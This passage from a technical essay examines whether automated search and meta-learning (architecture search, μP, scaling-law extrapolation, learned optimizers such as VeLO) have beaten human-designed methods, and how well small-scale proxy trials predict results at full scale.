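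Some optimizers do compare worse with their rivals in short training runs than in long ones. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) compares new optimizers with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, over runs of different lengths. Muon and SOAP save a roughly constant share of the training data at most lengths. ADANA does worse than both in short runs, but catches up with Muon and becomes competitive with SOAP as the runs get longer. An outer loop that selected optimizers based on short runs would discard ADANA.

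### Shared weights

Weight sharing goes further by replacing the separate training runs with one. The outer loop builds a large network that contains every candidate as a subset of its connections. At each step, it picks a candidate, trains that part of the network on one batch of data, and keeps the updated weights for later candidates that use the same connections. To score a candidate, it switches on only that candidate's connections and tests the network without further training. This cuts a search that once took thousands of GPU-days to about one GPU-day.

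Weight sharing can stand in for full training only if a design that does well with the shared weights also does well with weights of its own. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, using search spaces small enough that they could know the true ranking. For recurrent networks, they cut the space to 32 designs and trained each one separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They then ranked the same designs with shared weights in ten further runs.

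The average Kendall tau was −0.004, so the shared weights ordered a pair of designs correctly about half the time, no better than chance. The best run reached 0.282 and the worst −0.116. For convolutional networks, whose true accuracies came from an existing database of 423,624 trained designs, tau averaged 0.195 in the largest space, so about 60% of pairs were in the right order. In the smallest space it was 0.441. Tau fell as the space grew and more candidates shared the same weights.

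The poor ranking also worsened the search results. When Yu and colleagues gave two search algorithms the true accuracies from the database instead of shared-weight scores, the accuracy of the best designs the algorithms found rose from 93.33% to 94.11% and from 92.54% to 94.04%. With shared weights, the algorithms had done little better than picking designs at random. The improvement required no new training only because others had already trained every design in the database. Weight sharing may work better under other training schemes. An earlier experiment that randomly dropped paths through the large network found a strong correlation between shared-weight scores and true accuracies, though on a small sample of designs.

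### Carrying settings from narrow networks to wide ones

A proxy can also supply settings for the full-sized model, such as its learning rate. Normally the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting the settings so that the best values stay roughly the same as the width changes.

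A single unit computes h = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the weighted sum of its n inputs. With Adam, one training step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η. These changes tend to push h in the same direction, so h moves by an amount proportional to ηn. If the network becomes 16 times wider, the same learning rate moves h 16 times as far, which may make training unstable. Dividing η by 16 restores the original change in h. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) states the general rule that the learning rate for matrices of weights should fall in inverse proportion to width, while the rate for vector-like parameters stays the same. The starting weights are random and partly cancel out, so their sum grows only with √n, and μP shrinks them by that factor instead.

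According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced μP, and later work showed that it transfers settings tuned on smaller models to language models as large as GPT-3. The large model then doesn't need separate tuning, which removes one of the nested loops from the total compute.

The original theory covers only width. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate chosen for an image model of width 128 and depth 12 transferred well to wider models of the same depth, but not to a much deeper one. Researchers have proposed similar rules for depth. The theory also seems to explain only part of why learning rates transfer across widths. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight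 decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, keeps updates stable across widths.

Getting these rules wrong can make a good method look as if it stops working at scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that the speedup of matrix-based optimizers such as Muon over AdamW fell from 1.4× for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, used μP with weight decay scaled to width, and measured a steady speedup of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the speedup vanished. They could not fully reconcile the two sets of results, but they showed that small differences in loss, the error that training minimizes, can distort such a comparison. Loss falls so slowly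 with compute that a 2% difference in loss can mean a 40% difference in estimated compute.

### Extrapolating from scaling laws

The best design at one small size may not be the best at full size, so an outer loop can train each design at several small sizes, fit a scaling law to each design's results, and compare the predictions at full size. This assumes that each design keeps following the same curve at larger sizes. It also requires the fitted curves to be accurate far beyond the sizes tested, and they seldom are.

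Lourie and colleagues repeatedly fitted laws to fresh samples of 128 runs on models with between 4 and 34 million parameters. The fits agreed closely near those sizes but diverged at larger ones. At much larger sizes, a law's prediction depends mostly on its estimate of the irreducible error, the part that no amount of compute removes, and runs on small models provide little information about it. The laws predicted well over about one order of magnitude.

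Their test case was whether a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, should normalize its signals before or after each layer's main calculation, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They trained more than 1,500 models with up to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model. Within that range, normalizing first performed better, in line with current practice. But the prediction for larger models depended on an assumption about irreducible error. Normalizing afterwards came out ahead if each design had its own value, while normalizing first stayed ahead if both shared one. This assumption could not be tested with the small runs, so the researchers also relied on other evidence, such as how much easier it was to tune the design that normalizes first.

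### Designs that gain with scale

A more serious problem arises if some designs really do become more valuable as compute grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, later revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence that the Transformer is one such design. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

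They began with ablations, in which they changed one component of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute for the same performance. The gains were modest:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer's calculation instead of after | 1.87× |
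| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| Different learning rate schedules | under 1.05× |

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the gains from all the improvements, including the switch from the LSTM (the standard recurrent network before the Transformer), gives 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. An outer loop that tests components one at a time and multiplies the results would overestimate its progress in the same way.

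Gundlach and colleagues then trained three families of models at a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" one without four of the later improvements, and an LSTM. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted L = A × C^(−α) to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore depends on the target loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Reaching loss L takes compute proportional to L^(−1/α), so the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as L^(−(1/0.067 − 1/0.093)), or about L^(−4.2). Tightening the target from 3.4 to 2.5 multiplies the ratio by about 3.6, close to the observed change. Every tenfold increase in the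 LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

A search run only at small scale measures a design's initial advantage but not how that advantage grows with compute. A design whose advantage grows at the same rate as the Transformer's, but which needs twice as much compute as its rival in trials of 10¹⁶ FLOP, would draw level at around 10¹⁷ FLOP and be about 24 times as efficient at 10²². A small-scale search would have rejected it. Such a search would probably have kept the Transformer, which already clearly led the LSTM at the smallest scales tested. If the fitted curves are extended downwards, they cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, which a modern GPU can perform in less than a second. But the small-scale results would not have indicated how large the Transformer's lead would become.

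Human researchers have made this sort of mistake. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws advised developers to spend most extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they were to use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Later researchers attributed the earlier advice partly to the small size of the models OpenAI had studied. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction improved efficiency by 3.7× at 2023 compute levels. They estimate total algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360×, and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to this correction and the switch to Transformers. If that is right, algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, which complicates forecasts that treat the two as separate.

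The measurements are much firmer evidence than the extrapolations. No model had more than 29 million parameters. The 2023 figures extend the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude, far beyond the range over which Lourie and colleagues found such laws reliable. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. The tuning was also limited. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each size, whereas Lourie and colleagues needed 256 configurations to get an accurate law for small models. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow their gap with Transformers, just as better settings kept Muon's advantage from shrinking. However, an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, and the extrapolated advantage at 2017 compute levels, 77×, is near an independent estimate of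 60×.

An outer loop that runs small trials selects whatever works best with little computation, so it could automate the mistake that Sutton described in "The Bitter Lesson."

### Small-scale finds that transferred

Unlike the Transformer, most improvements seem to help about equally at every scale. The modern and retro Transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the combined benefit of the four later changes was about the same at every scale tested. Even if the small difference between 0.093 and 0.089 is real, it would increase that benefit by only about 1.6× over five orders of magnitude. AdamW's advantage over plain gradient descent was also roughly constant. Small models are well suited to finding improvements of this kind.

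*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth et al., 2026) tested a complete search at small scale. Language models wrote programs that chose about 2.6% of the documents in a large training collection, using features such as length, repetitiveness and how predictable the text was. To score each program, the outer loop trained four copies of a 125-million-parameter model on a sample of the documents it chose, which took about ten minutes per copy on one GPU. A search of 200 programs therefore took about 133 GPU-hours. *AutoData* then used the winning programs to choose training data for models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

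The programs that the search found gave the best predictions of held-out text at every size from 125 to 897 million parameters, but at 1.3 billion they only matched a random selection. The gains were small throughout. At 897 million parameters, the error fell from 0.7346 to 0.7334 bits per byte. Scores on 22 other tasks were mostly higher too, but the differences were not statistically significant.

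The detailed results are less reassuring than the headline result. The program with the lowest prediction error at 125 million parameters no longer beat random selection at 897 million. The best program at 537 and 897 million came from a separate search that rewarded scores on the 22 tasks. At 125 million, its prediction error was higher than random selection's (0.9529 against 0.9484), so a search based only on prediction error would have rejected it. Large differences were more stable. For example, a well-known quality classifier did much worse than random selection at every size.

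*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in architecture. It compared 19 changes with a standard Transformer of 1.2 billion parameters, and repeated some of the tests at 3 billion. All seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size still helped, and both harmful ones still hurt. But the order of the seven at 1.2 billion did not predict their order at 3 billion. The top one fell to sixth, and the one ranked seventh among all the changes rose to first. With only seven changes and mostly one run each, noise could explain much of this reordering.

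### What can safely be sought cheaply

Small trials work best for rejecting clearly bad changes and finding a group of promising ones, but choosing the best of that group takes larger runs. They are safest for testing changes to standard components, such as activations, position encodings and optimizers, because the benefits tend to stay roughly constant as scale increases, provided that each candidate is tuned fairly. Learning rates are also safe to tune on a narrow model if the full model has a similar depth and the outer loop applies the right scaling rules.

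Training stability has to be tested near the final model size. Three of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tried at 3 billion parameters made training break down. One of these was among only two changes that had shown a clear benefit at 1.2 billion parameters. Training with that change broke down in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

Choices about data are riskier than choices about components. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better on a small model. They explain this by the effect of one training step on the validation error:

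−η(g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation data and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation error. The first term measures whether the dataset pushes the model in a useful direction. The second depends on curvature, and at ordinary learning rates it can be large enough to change the ranking. With a very low learning rate it almost disappears. Training the small models that way gave a Spearman coefficient above 0.95 between the rankings of 23 datasets on a 125-million-parameter model and on a fully tuned one with a billion parameters.

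That remedy does not cover every choice about data. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited dataset. With a Wikipedia-derived dataset, 36 repetitions beat 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 clearly beat 36 for one with 80 million. The best number of repetitions depends on the size of the model, so trials on a single small model cannot determine the best number for a larger one.

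Loss can also be a poor guide to a model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities whenever they have the same loss. Zhao and colleagues found that some changes to attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates words to one another, break this pattern. One change raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy on 12 tasks by 16 percentage points. An outer loop that alters attention should therefore test abilities directly.

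Searching at one small size is least suitable for new architectures and new rules for dividing compute between model and data, because their value may lie mainly in how they scale. Testing each finalist at several sizes gives some protection. If data is scaled in proportion to model size, runs at a hundredth, a thirtieth and a tenth of the final size together use about 1.1% of the compute of a full run. They would reveal a design that was catching up as size increased, but not one that begins to improve only above a tenth of the final size.

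## Has automated architecture search beaten designs made by people?

Automated search beat hand-designed architectures on accuracy for a few years, mainly in image recognition. In 2018 and 2019, searches at Google produced the most accurate published image classifiers, which often needed less computation per image than hand-designed ones. It is harder to say how much the search contributed, because people had already made most of the design choices. Language model developers kept the hand-designed Transformer and made it bigger. They have since used search mainly to make trained models cheaper to run.

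### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2019

After Zoph and Le's 22,400-GPU-day search on CIFAR-10, Zoph and colleagues turned to ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Training thousands of candidates on ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so they narrowed the search by hand. The controller designed only two small modules, called cells, one that keeps the image the same size and one that halves it. The researchers decided how the cells would stack and chose the 13 operations the controller could use, all already common in published networks. They ran the search on CIFAR-10, then stacked more copies of the best cells into a large network, NASNet, and trained it from scratch on ImageNet.

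The search that produced NASNet used 500 GPUs for four days (2,000 GPU-days). NASNet classified 82.7% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 81.5% for the best published hand-designed network, and needed about a quarter less computation per image. Part of this 1.2-point lead came from a new training trick that randomly drops paths through the network. Later work at Google estimated that this trick added 0.3 points. SENet, a hand-designed network not yet published at the time, also reached 82.7% but needed 1.8 times as much computation per image as NASNet.

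*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) searched the same space by evolution. The program kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it picked 25 at random, copied the best of them with one small random change, trained the copy, and removed the oldest network in the population. Removing the oldest network instead of the worst guards against noise, because a design that scored well by luck soon dies out unless its copies also score well when the program trains them.

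One run of the evolution used 450 GPUs for about a week, or 3,150 GPU-days. Real and colleagues ran it five times and kept the best network, AmoebaNet-A, so finding it took about 15,750 GPU-days, not counting the runs used to tune the method. AmoebaNet-A scored 82.8% at NASNet's size and a record 83.9% when enlarged to use 4.5 times as much computation. Another Google project, GPipe, then enlarged an AmoebaNet again, to 557 million parameters, and reached 84.3%. Both increases came from making the network larger, with no further search.

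Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, matched that 84.3% with 66 million parameters. They began with a search for a small network, in which the score was

accuracy × (operations / target)^(−0.07).

Under this formula, halving a network's computation counts as much as a relative gain in accuracy of about 5%. The winner, EfficientNet-B0, was then enlarged using a rule devised by people, which multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and image resolution by 1.15 at each step up in size. Computation grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so each step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9. The three factors came from a small grid search on B0, because a search around the large networks would have taken too much computation.

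| Network | Origin | ImageNet accuracy | Operations per image (billions) | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPN-131 | Hand-made | 81.5% | 32.0 | none |
| SENet | Hand-made | 82.7% | 42.3 | none |
| NASNet-A | Search | 82.7% | 23.8 | 2,000 GPU-days |
| AmoebaNet-A | Search | 82.8% | 23.1 | 3,150 GPU-days per run |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | Search, then scaling | 83.9% | 104 | no further search |
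| EfficientNet-B4 | Search, then scaling | 82.9% | 4.2 | not stated |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Search, then scaling | 84.3% | 37 | not stated |

The scaling rule also improved hand-made networks. It raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard design from 2015, from 76.0% to 78.8% with about four times the computation, while adding depth alone raised it to 78.1%. But the base network mattered more. Even when Tan and Le increased only B0's resolution, it reached 79.1% with about a ninth of the enlarged ResNet-50's computation.

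But search produced only part of the base network. Its main building block came from MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network for phones, and Tan and Le added a component from SENet. They also used newer training methods, including a recipe for distorting the training images that came from an automated search, and they credited the results to a combination of architecture, scaling and training settings. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) separated these factors in *Revisiting ResNets*. With better training and scaling, the old ResNet design reached accuracies similar to EfficientNet's and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on TPUs. EfficientNet's low operation count had never translated fully into speed. EfficientNet-B1 needed 16 times fewer operations than the hand-designed ResNet-152 but ran only 5.7 times faster on an ordinary processor.

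In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut photographs into patches and fed them to a nearly unmodified Transformer, a general hand-made design with little built-in knowledge of images. With a very large set of extra training images, it scored 88.55% on ImageNet, about level with the best EfficientNet, a design found by automated search. Pretraining the Transformer took roughly 2,500 TPU-core-days, compared with 12,300 for the EfficientNet.

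### How well do random designs do?

If Brooks is right that human knowledge has only moved into the search space, designs drawn at random from that space should do nearly as well as designs found by search. Early papers compared two leading methods with random baselines that were too weak, because they tried only between one and 24 designs.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much compute as DARTS, a leading weight-sharing method that uses gradients to learn which options to keep. Their random search used a version of successive halving, which stopped training poor designs early and kept the best quarter at each stage.

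| | Penn Treebank (perplexity) | CIFAR-10 (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Lower is better in both columns. On Penn Treebank, random search with early stopping tried more than 300 designs in two GPU-days, the same compute as DARTS used. On CIFAR-10 it tried more than 700 in nine GPU-days, while DARTS took ten. DARTS did better on both, but by much less than earlier papers had suggested. Random search with shared weights did slightly better than DARTS on text and slightly worse on images. A second run of it on Penn Treebank gave 56.5 instead of 55.5, so chance affected the results more than the choice between these methods.

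Shared weights worked here even though Yu and colleagues found that they rank designs little better than chance in some search spaces. Both results can hold if most designs in this space are good, because a poor ranking then does little harm.

People also remained competitive on text. A hand-made LSTM with an improved output layer had a perplexity of 54.4, better than every searched design in the comparison. Li and Talwalkar expected the same output layer to improve the searched cells too, so this doesn't prove that the hand-made cell was better. Stronger evidence is that tuning the settings of an ordinary LSTM for 13 GPU-days gave a perplexity of 56.3, about the same as a random search over new architectures.

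In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every design in a search space. They limited the cells to seven nodes, nine connections and three operations, which left about 423,000 distinct networks. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of about five million runs and more than 100 TPU-years. Yu and colleagues later relied on the resulting database. It shows which design in the space is best, and no search there could do better than that design.

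The best of the 423,000 cell designs reached 94.32% accuracy. Cells modelled on two hand-made networks, ResNet and Inception, reached 93.12% and 92.95%, so a perfect search would have gained 1.2 points over the ResNet-based cell. Most of the designs scored above 90%, and the two hand-made cells were close to the best available for their training time.

The search algorithm did make a difference. A random draw had about one chance in 50,000 of picking one of the dozen best designs. Ying and colleagues used the database to simulate 500 runs of each of several search methods. Evolution and the two best statistical methods began to outperform random search after about 25 designs, and they reached random search's final accuracy with about a fifth of the compute. Methods that relied on early stopping gained less than usual, because short training runs were a poor guide to how these designs ranked.

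Many researchers concluded from such results that much of the gain came from the search space. People had chosen the operations, the way cells stack and the training recipe, and had excluded most bad networks before the search began. Zoph and colleagues had already noticed that random search did reasonably well in their space, and took this as a sign that they had built the space well. Their method did find good designs with a fivefold saving over random search, but people had already built a space that contained those designs.

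### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) applied evolutionary architecture search to language. The search started from the hand-designed Transformer, because starting from random designs gave worse results, and scored candidates on English-to-German translation. To save compute, it gave candidates more training steps only as they passed successive score thresholds.

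The resulting network, the Evolved Transformer, matched the quality of the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. At its largest size it set a record of 29.8 on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. It beat the Transformer by the most at the smallest size, 7 million parameters, where it scored 0.7 BLEU higher. Google used the design in 2020 for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, but the design did not become standard. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested many changes to the Transformer in one codebase and found that the Evolved Transformer did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

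*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes a search meant to rely less on human design choices. The search also started from the Transformer, but it modified programs made of basic mathematical operations, so it could change the inside of the Transformer's components as well as their arrangement. Two simple changes accounted for most of the gain. One squares the output of the activation function, and the other adds a small convolution, which mixes neighbouring words, after the projections that feed attention.

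With 500 million parameters, Primer reached the same quality as T5, Google's 2019 version of the Transformer, with a quarter of the training compute. At 1.9 billion parameters, it matched a Transformer's performance on new tasks with a third of the compute. So and colleagues also found that Primer's advantage grew with scale, as one would expect from Clune's view, whereas the Evolved Transformer's shrank. But the largest models they tested were small by current standards, and later improvements to the Transformer may overlap with Primer's. Developers did adopt Primer's squared activation, a one-line code change, in models that were otherwise designed by hand, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 language models.

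### How much carbon did the Evolved Transformer cost?

The search for the Evolved Transformer became a standard example of AI's environmental impact. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the search had emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimated 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

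Most of the difference comes from C, the compute per inner run in the cost formula. So, Liang and Le had reported 979 million training steps in total, and had said that their base model took ten hours to train for 300,000 steps on a TPU. Strubell and colleagues put the two together:

979 million / 300,000 × 10 hours ≈ 32,600 TPU-hours.

They then converted this into GPU time and used average figures for electricity and emissions. But the search had run most of its steps on smaller proxy models, which need far less compute per step. According to Patterson and colleagues, the estimate was 18.7 times too high even for an organisation with typical hardware. Google's more efficient chips and data centres accounted for the remaining factor of about 4.7.

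Patterson and colleagues' figure is more reliable because their team included So, Liang and Le, who had run the search and knew what it trained. Strubell and colleagues had to work from the published description, so it was reasonable for them to assume average hardware. Their error was to assume that each proxy step took as much compute as a full-sized one. The same mistake is easy to make with any outer loop whose published description gives the number of trials but not their size.

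### Searching inside trained language models

Large language models mostly continued to use the Transformer, with improvements that researchers found by hand. One likely reason is the compute required. A search over architectures for pretraining has to train its candidates from scratch, and small trials, which would take less compute, are least reliable for this kind of choice. Once a model is trained, however, a search can replace parts of it and reuse the rest. This can make the model faster, but it does not show which architecture would have learned best.

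In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) searched for a more efficient version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each layer, they trained replacements that needed less compute to imitate the original layer's output, and scored each one separately. An optimization program then picked the combination with the best total score that fit the memory and speed limits. This avoids most of the compute of a nested search, because a model with 80 layers and ten options per layer has 10⁸⁰ possible combinations but needs only 800 small trials. The resulting 51-billion-parameter model generated text 2.17 times faster, ran on a single H100 GPU and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. Training it took at most 45 billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 15 trillion for the original.

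*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), also from Nvidia, searched for the layers that most need full attention. Full attention compares each new word with every earlier one, so generation slows down as the text grows. Gu and colleagues kept full attention in those layers, replaced it elsewhere with a faster block of their own design, and then searched over that block's dimensions. Their 2-billion-parameter model matched or beat similar-sized open models on accuracy and generated text up to 53.6 times faster on very long inputs, where full attention is slowest.

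The most flexible of these systems is a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow. In *Super Apriel*, Ostapenko, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of the model's 48 layers four interchangeable kinds of attention, including full attention, which allows 4⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²⁸, arrangements. They trained all the options together by choosing one at random for each layer at every step and teaching the model to imitate the original model.

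Testing an arrangement then took seconds, with no further training. Even so, nobody could test them all, so the search predicted the quality of an arrangement x with a sum

S(x) = Σᵢ Vᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ Vᵢ,ᵢ₊₁(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) + …,

where xᵢ is the kind of attention in layer i, the first terms measure what each choice contributes alone, and the second measure how neighbouring choices affect each other. It estimated these values from tested arrangements. Because only nearby layers interact in the formula, a program could work through the layers in order and find the best predicted arrangement at every speed within seconds.

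The recommended arrangements generated text between 2.9 and 10.7 times faster than the original and kept between 96% and 77% of its quality, so the fastest is a much weaker model. The search tended to leave full attention in the middle layers, roughly the 18th to the 28th, whereas designers often space it evenly. The shared training used about 70,000 H100 GPU-hours, or 2,900 GPU-days. One AmoebaNet run used a similar amount of chip time but far less computation, because its chips were much slower. Based on the reported training speed, fine-tuning on 60 billion tokens took about 9,900 more GPU-hours.

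Ostapenko and colleagues also tried a version with 0.5 billion parameters to see whether a smaller model could guide the choice. At both sizes, the overall ranking of 1,000 random arrangements hardly changed during training. But the ranking of the best arrangements for a given speed kept shifting in the large model, while it was stable in the small one, so a developer who relied on the small model would have thought it safe to choose early in training.

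### Language models as architects

If the search space matters most, the next step is to automate its design. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to do this. The model first proposed architectures, received their scores and proposed more, for up to 160 trials. It then divided the best architecture into as many as 20 slots and wrote up to eight alternatives for each. Finally, the evolution method behind AmoebaNet searched combinations of these alternatives for up to another 160 trials.

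Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 17 small tasks, including classifying heart recordings, solving equations for fluid flow and finding cosmic-ray hits in telescope images. It had the best result on 11 of them. Ten of the tasks came with a network designed by experts for that kind of problem, and the system beat the expert network on all ten. On CIFAR-100, for example, its error was 15.5%, compared with 19.4% for the expert network and 24.0% for a relative of DARTS. The main runs cost $988, including $220 for the language model and the rest for renting GPUs.

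The expert networks are a weaker test than they sound, because they came from a benchmark published in 2022 and several were far smaller than the networks that beat them. Size doesn't explain everything, though. When Jeong and colleagues reran the system on three tasks with a limit on parameters, the smaller networks did even better on two. The search also used much more compute than older methods. For CIFAR-100 it took 285 GPU-hours, although on slower GPUs, compared with 9.5 for the DARTS relative.

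Most of the system's success came from the language model, whose own best design already beat every published baseline on 10 of the 17 tasks. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each, the evolutionary stage gave a significant further gain on three. Within the language model's search space, random search did about as well as evolution, with each doing better on three of the six tasks. On CIFARTile, which uses tiled photographs, 160 random trials in that space led to an error of 11.3%, while 1,000 random trials in an earlier, very general space led to 69.1%. These results match Li and Talwalkar's, except that a language model designed the space. None of the tasks involved large models or generating text, so the system has not yet competed with the Transformer where the Transformer is strongest.

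### The verdict under each reading

On the scaling reading, search has mostly failed to beat designs made by people. None of the image papers gave a hand-made network the compute that the search had used, so their wins don't show that search is better at equal total compute. NASNet's advantage over SENet was equivalent to a 1.8-fold reduction in computation per image, while developers of language models have since increased training compute by many orders of magnitude. The designs that lasted, ResNet and the Transformer, were simple and hand-made, and kept improving with better training and more compute. The main evidence in favor of search is Primer, with a reported threefold saving in compute that grows with scale. On the scaling reading, a search should fail to find such a saving, which would be useful at any compute budget if it held for today's largest models.

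The evidence favors the automation reading, but only in part. Search beat people at arranging components, first in image classifiers and later inside trained language models, and used less and less compute per trial. But people invented convolution, attention and nearly all the other components, and the searches that started with the least human design did worst. If Clune is right, the share of the design left to people should shrink as compute grows. From 2018 to 2025, large models showed little sign of this, because the searches only rearranged parts of a finished network. Jeong and colleagues' system is the clearest step toward what Clune predicts, since no person designed its search spaces. But it relied on a language model that had learned about architectures from published research, so by Sutton's standard it still depends on human knowledge.

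## Have learned optimizers and learned training rules beaten hand-made ones?

Architecture searches such as those behind NASNet and Primer found networks that still learned by update rules people had written. Clune expected an outer loop to find better learning rules too. Such a rule could be more valuable than an architecture, because one rule can train many networks. A meta-learned rule has beaten hand-made ones at training agents to play video games. Learned optimizers have beaten hand-made ones on small models, but people still train the largest language models with hand-designed optimizers.

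### How a learned optimizer works

A learned optimizer replaces the fixed update rule θ − ηg, where g is the gradient, with a small neural network:

θ ← θ − U(g, …; φ),

where φ stands for the weights of the small network and the dots for its other inputs. These usually include each parameter's current value and running averages of its recent gradients, which Adam also uses. The optimizer applies the same small network to every parameter separately. An optimizer meta-trained on models with a thousand parameters can therefore also train a model with a billion, although it may do so badly.

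In a common design, the small network gives two numbers for each parameter, a direction d and a magnitude m, and the parameter moves by

0.001 × d × e^(0.001m).

The small constants keep meta-training stable. The weights φ start out random, so the optimizer is useless at first. The outer loop uses the current optimizer to train a model on a task, such as classifying small images, then measures the loss and adjusts φ to lower it next time. Most recent systems estimate this adjustment with evolution strategies, because gradients through a long training run take a lot of memory and often explode or vanish.

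The learned optimizer's network has to be tiny because it runs once for every parameter at every training step. A larger network might need fewer steps, but each step would take longer, and a simple hand-designed optimizer could use that time to take more steps.

### VeLO

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), from Google, is the largest known attempt to learn an optimizer. It divides the optimizer into two networks. The larger one, an LSTM with 512 units, runs once per step for each block of parameters, such as the weight matrix of one layer. It takes in statistics about the block, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, and outputs the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each. The tiny network then computes the update for every parameter in the block. At each step, a matrix with a million entries needs a million runs of the tiny network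 but only one of the LSTM. The user has to tell VeLO how many steps the run will last, but doesn't have to tune a learning rate.

A program generated VeLO's meta-training tasks by combining model types, sizes and datasets at random. The tasks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. The outer loop trained every model to completion before scoring the optimizer, which takes much more compute than stopping partway but measures the final loss directly. Each update to VeLO drew on 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. Meta-training ran on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs for about four weeks and took about 4,000 TPU-months in total. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put this at roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

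Metz and colleagues tested the learned optimizer VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough for one chip to finish in under an hour. They measured its speed by how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, would need to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, more than four times faster on about half of them, and more than 16 times faster on 14%. They also compared it with a stronger baseline, a variant of AdamW called NAdamW, whose settings, including the learning rate schedule, were tuned over 1,000 trials per task. A single run of VeLO did better on more than 85% of the tasks. If an optimizer could do this on every task, developers would no longer need most of the nested loops they now run to tune optimizer settings.

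Metz and colleagues expected that as compute and data grew, meta-learned algorithms would replace every hand-designed part of machine learning, including loss functions and training curricula. The automation reading of the bitter lesson leads to the same conclusion.

They also reported where VeLO failed:

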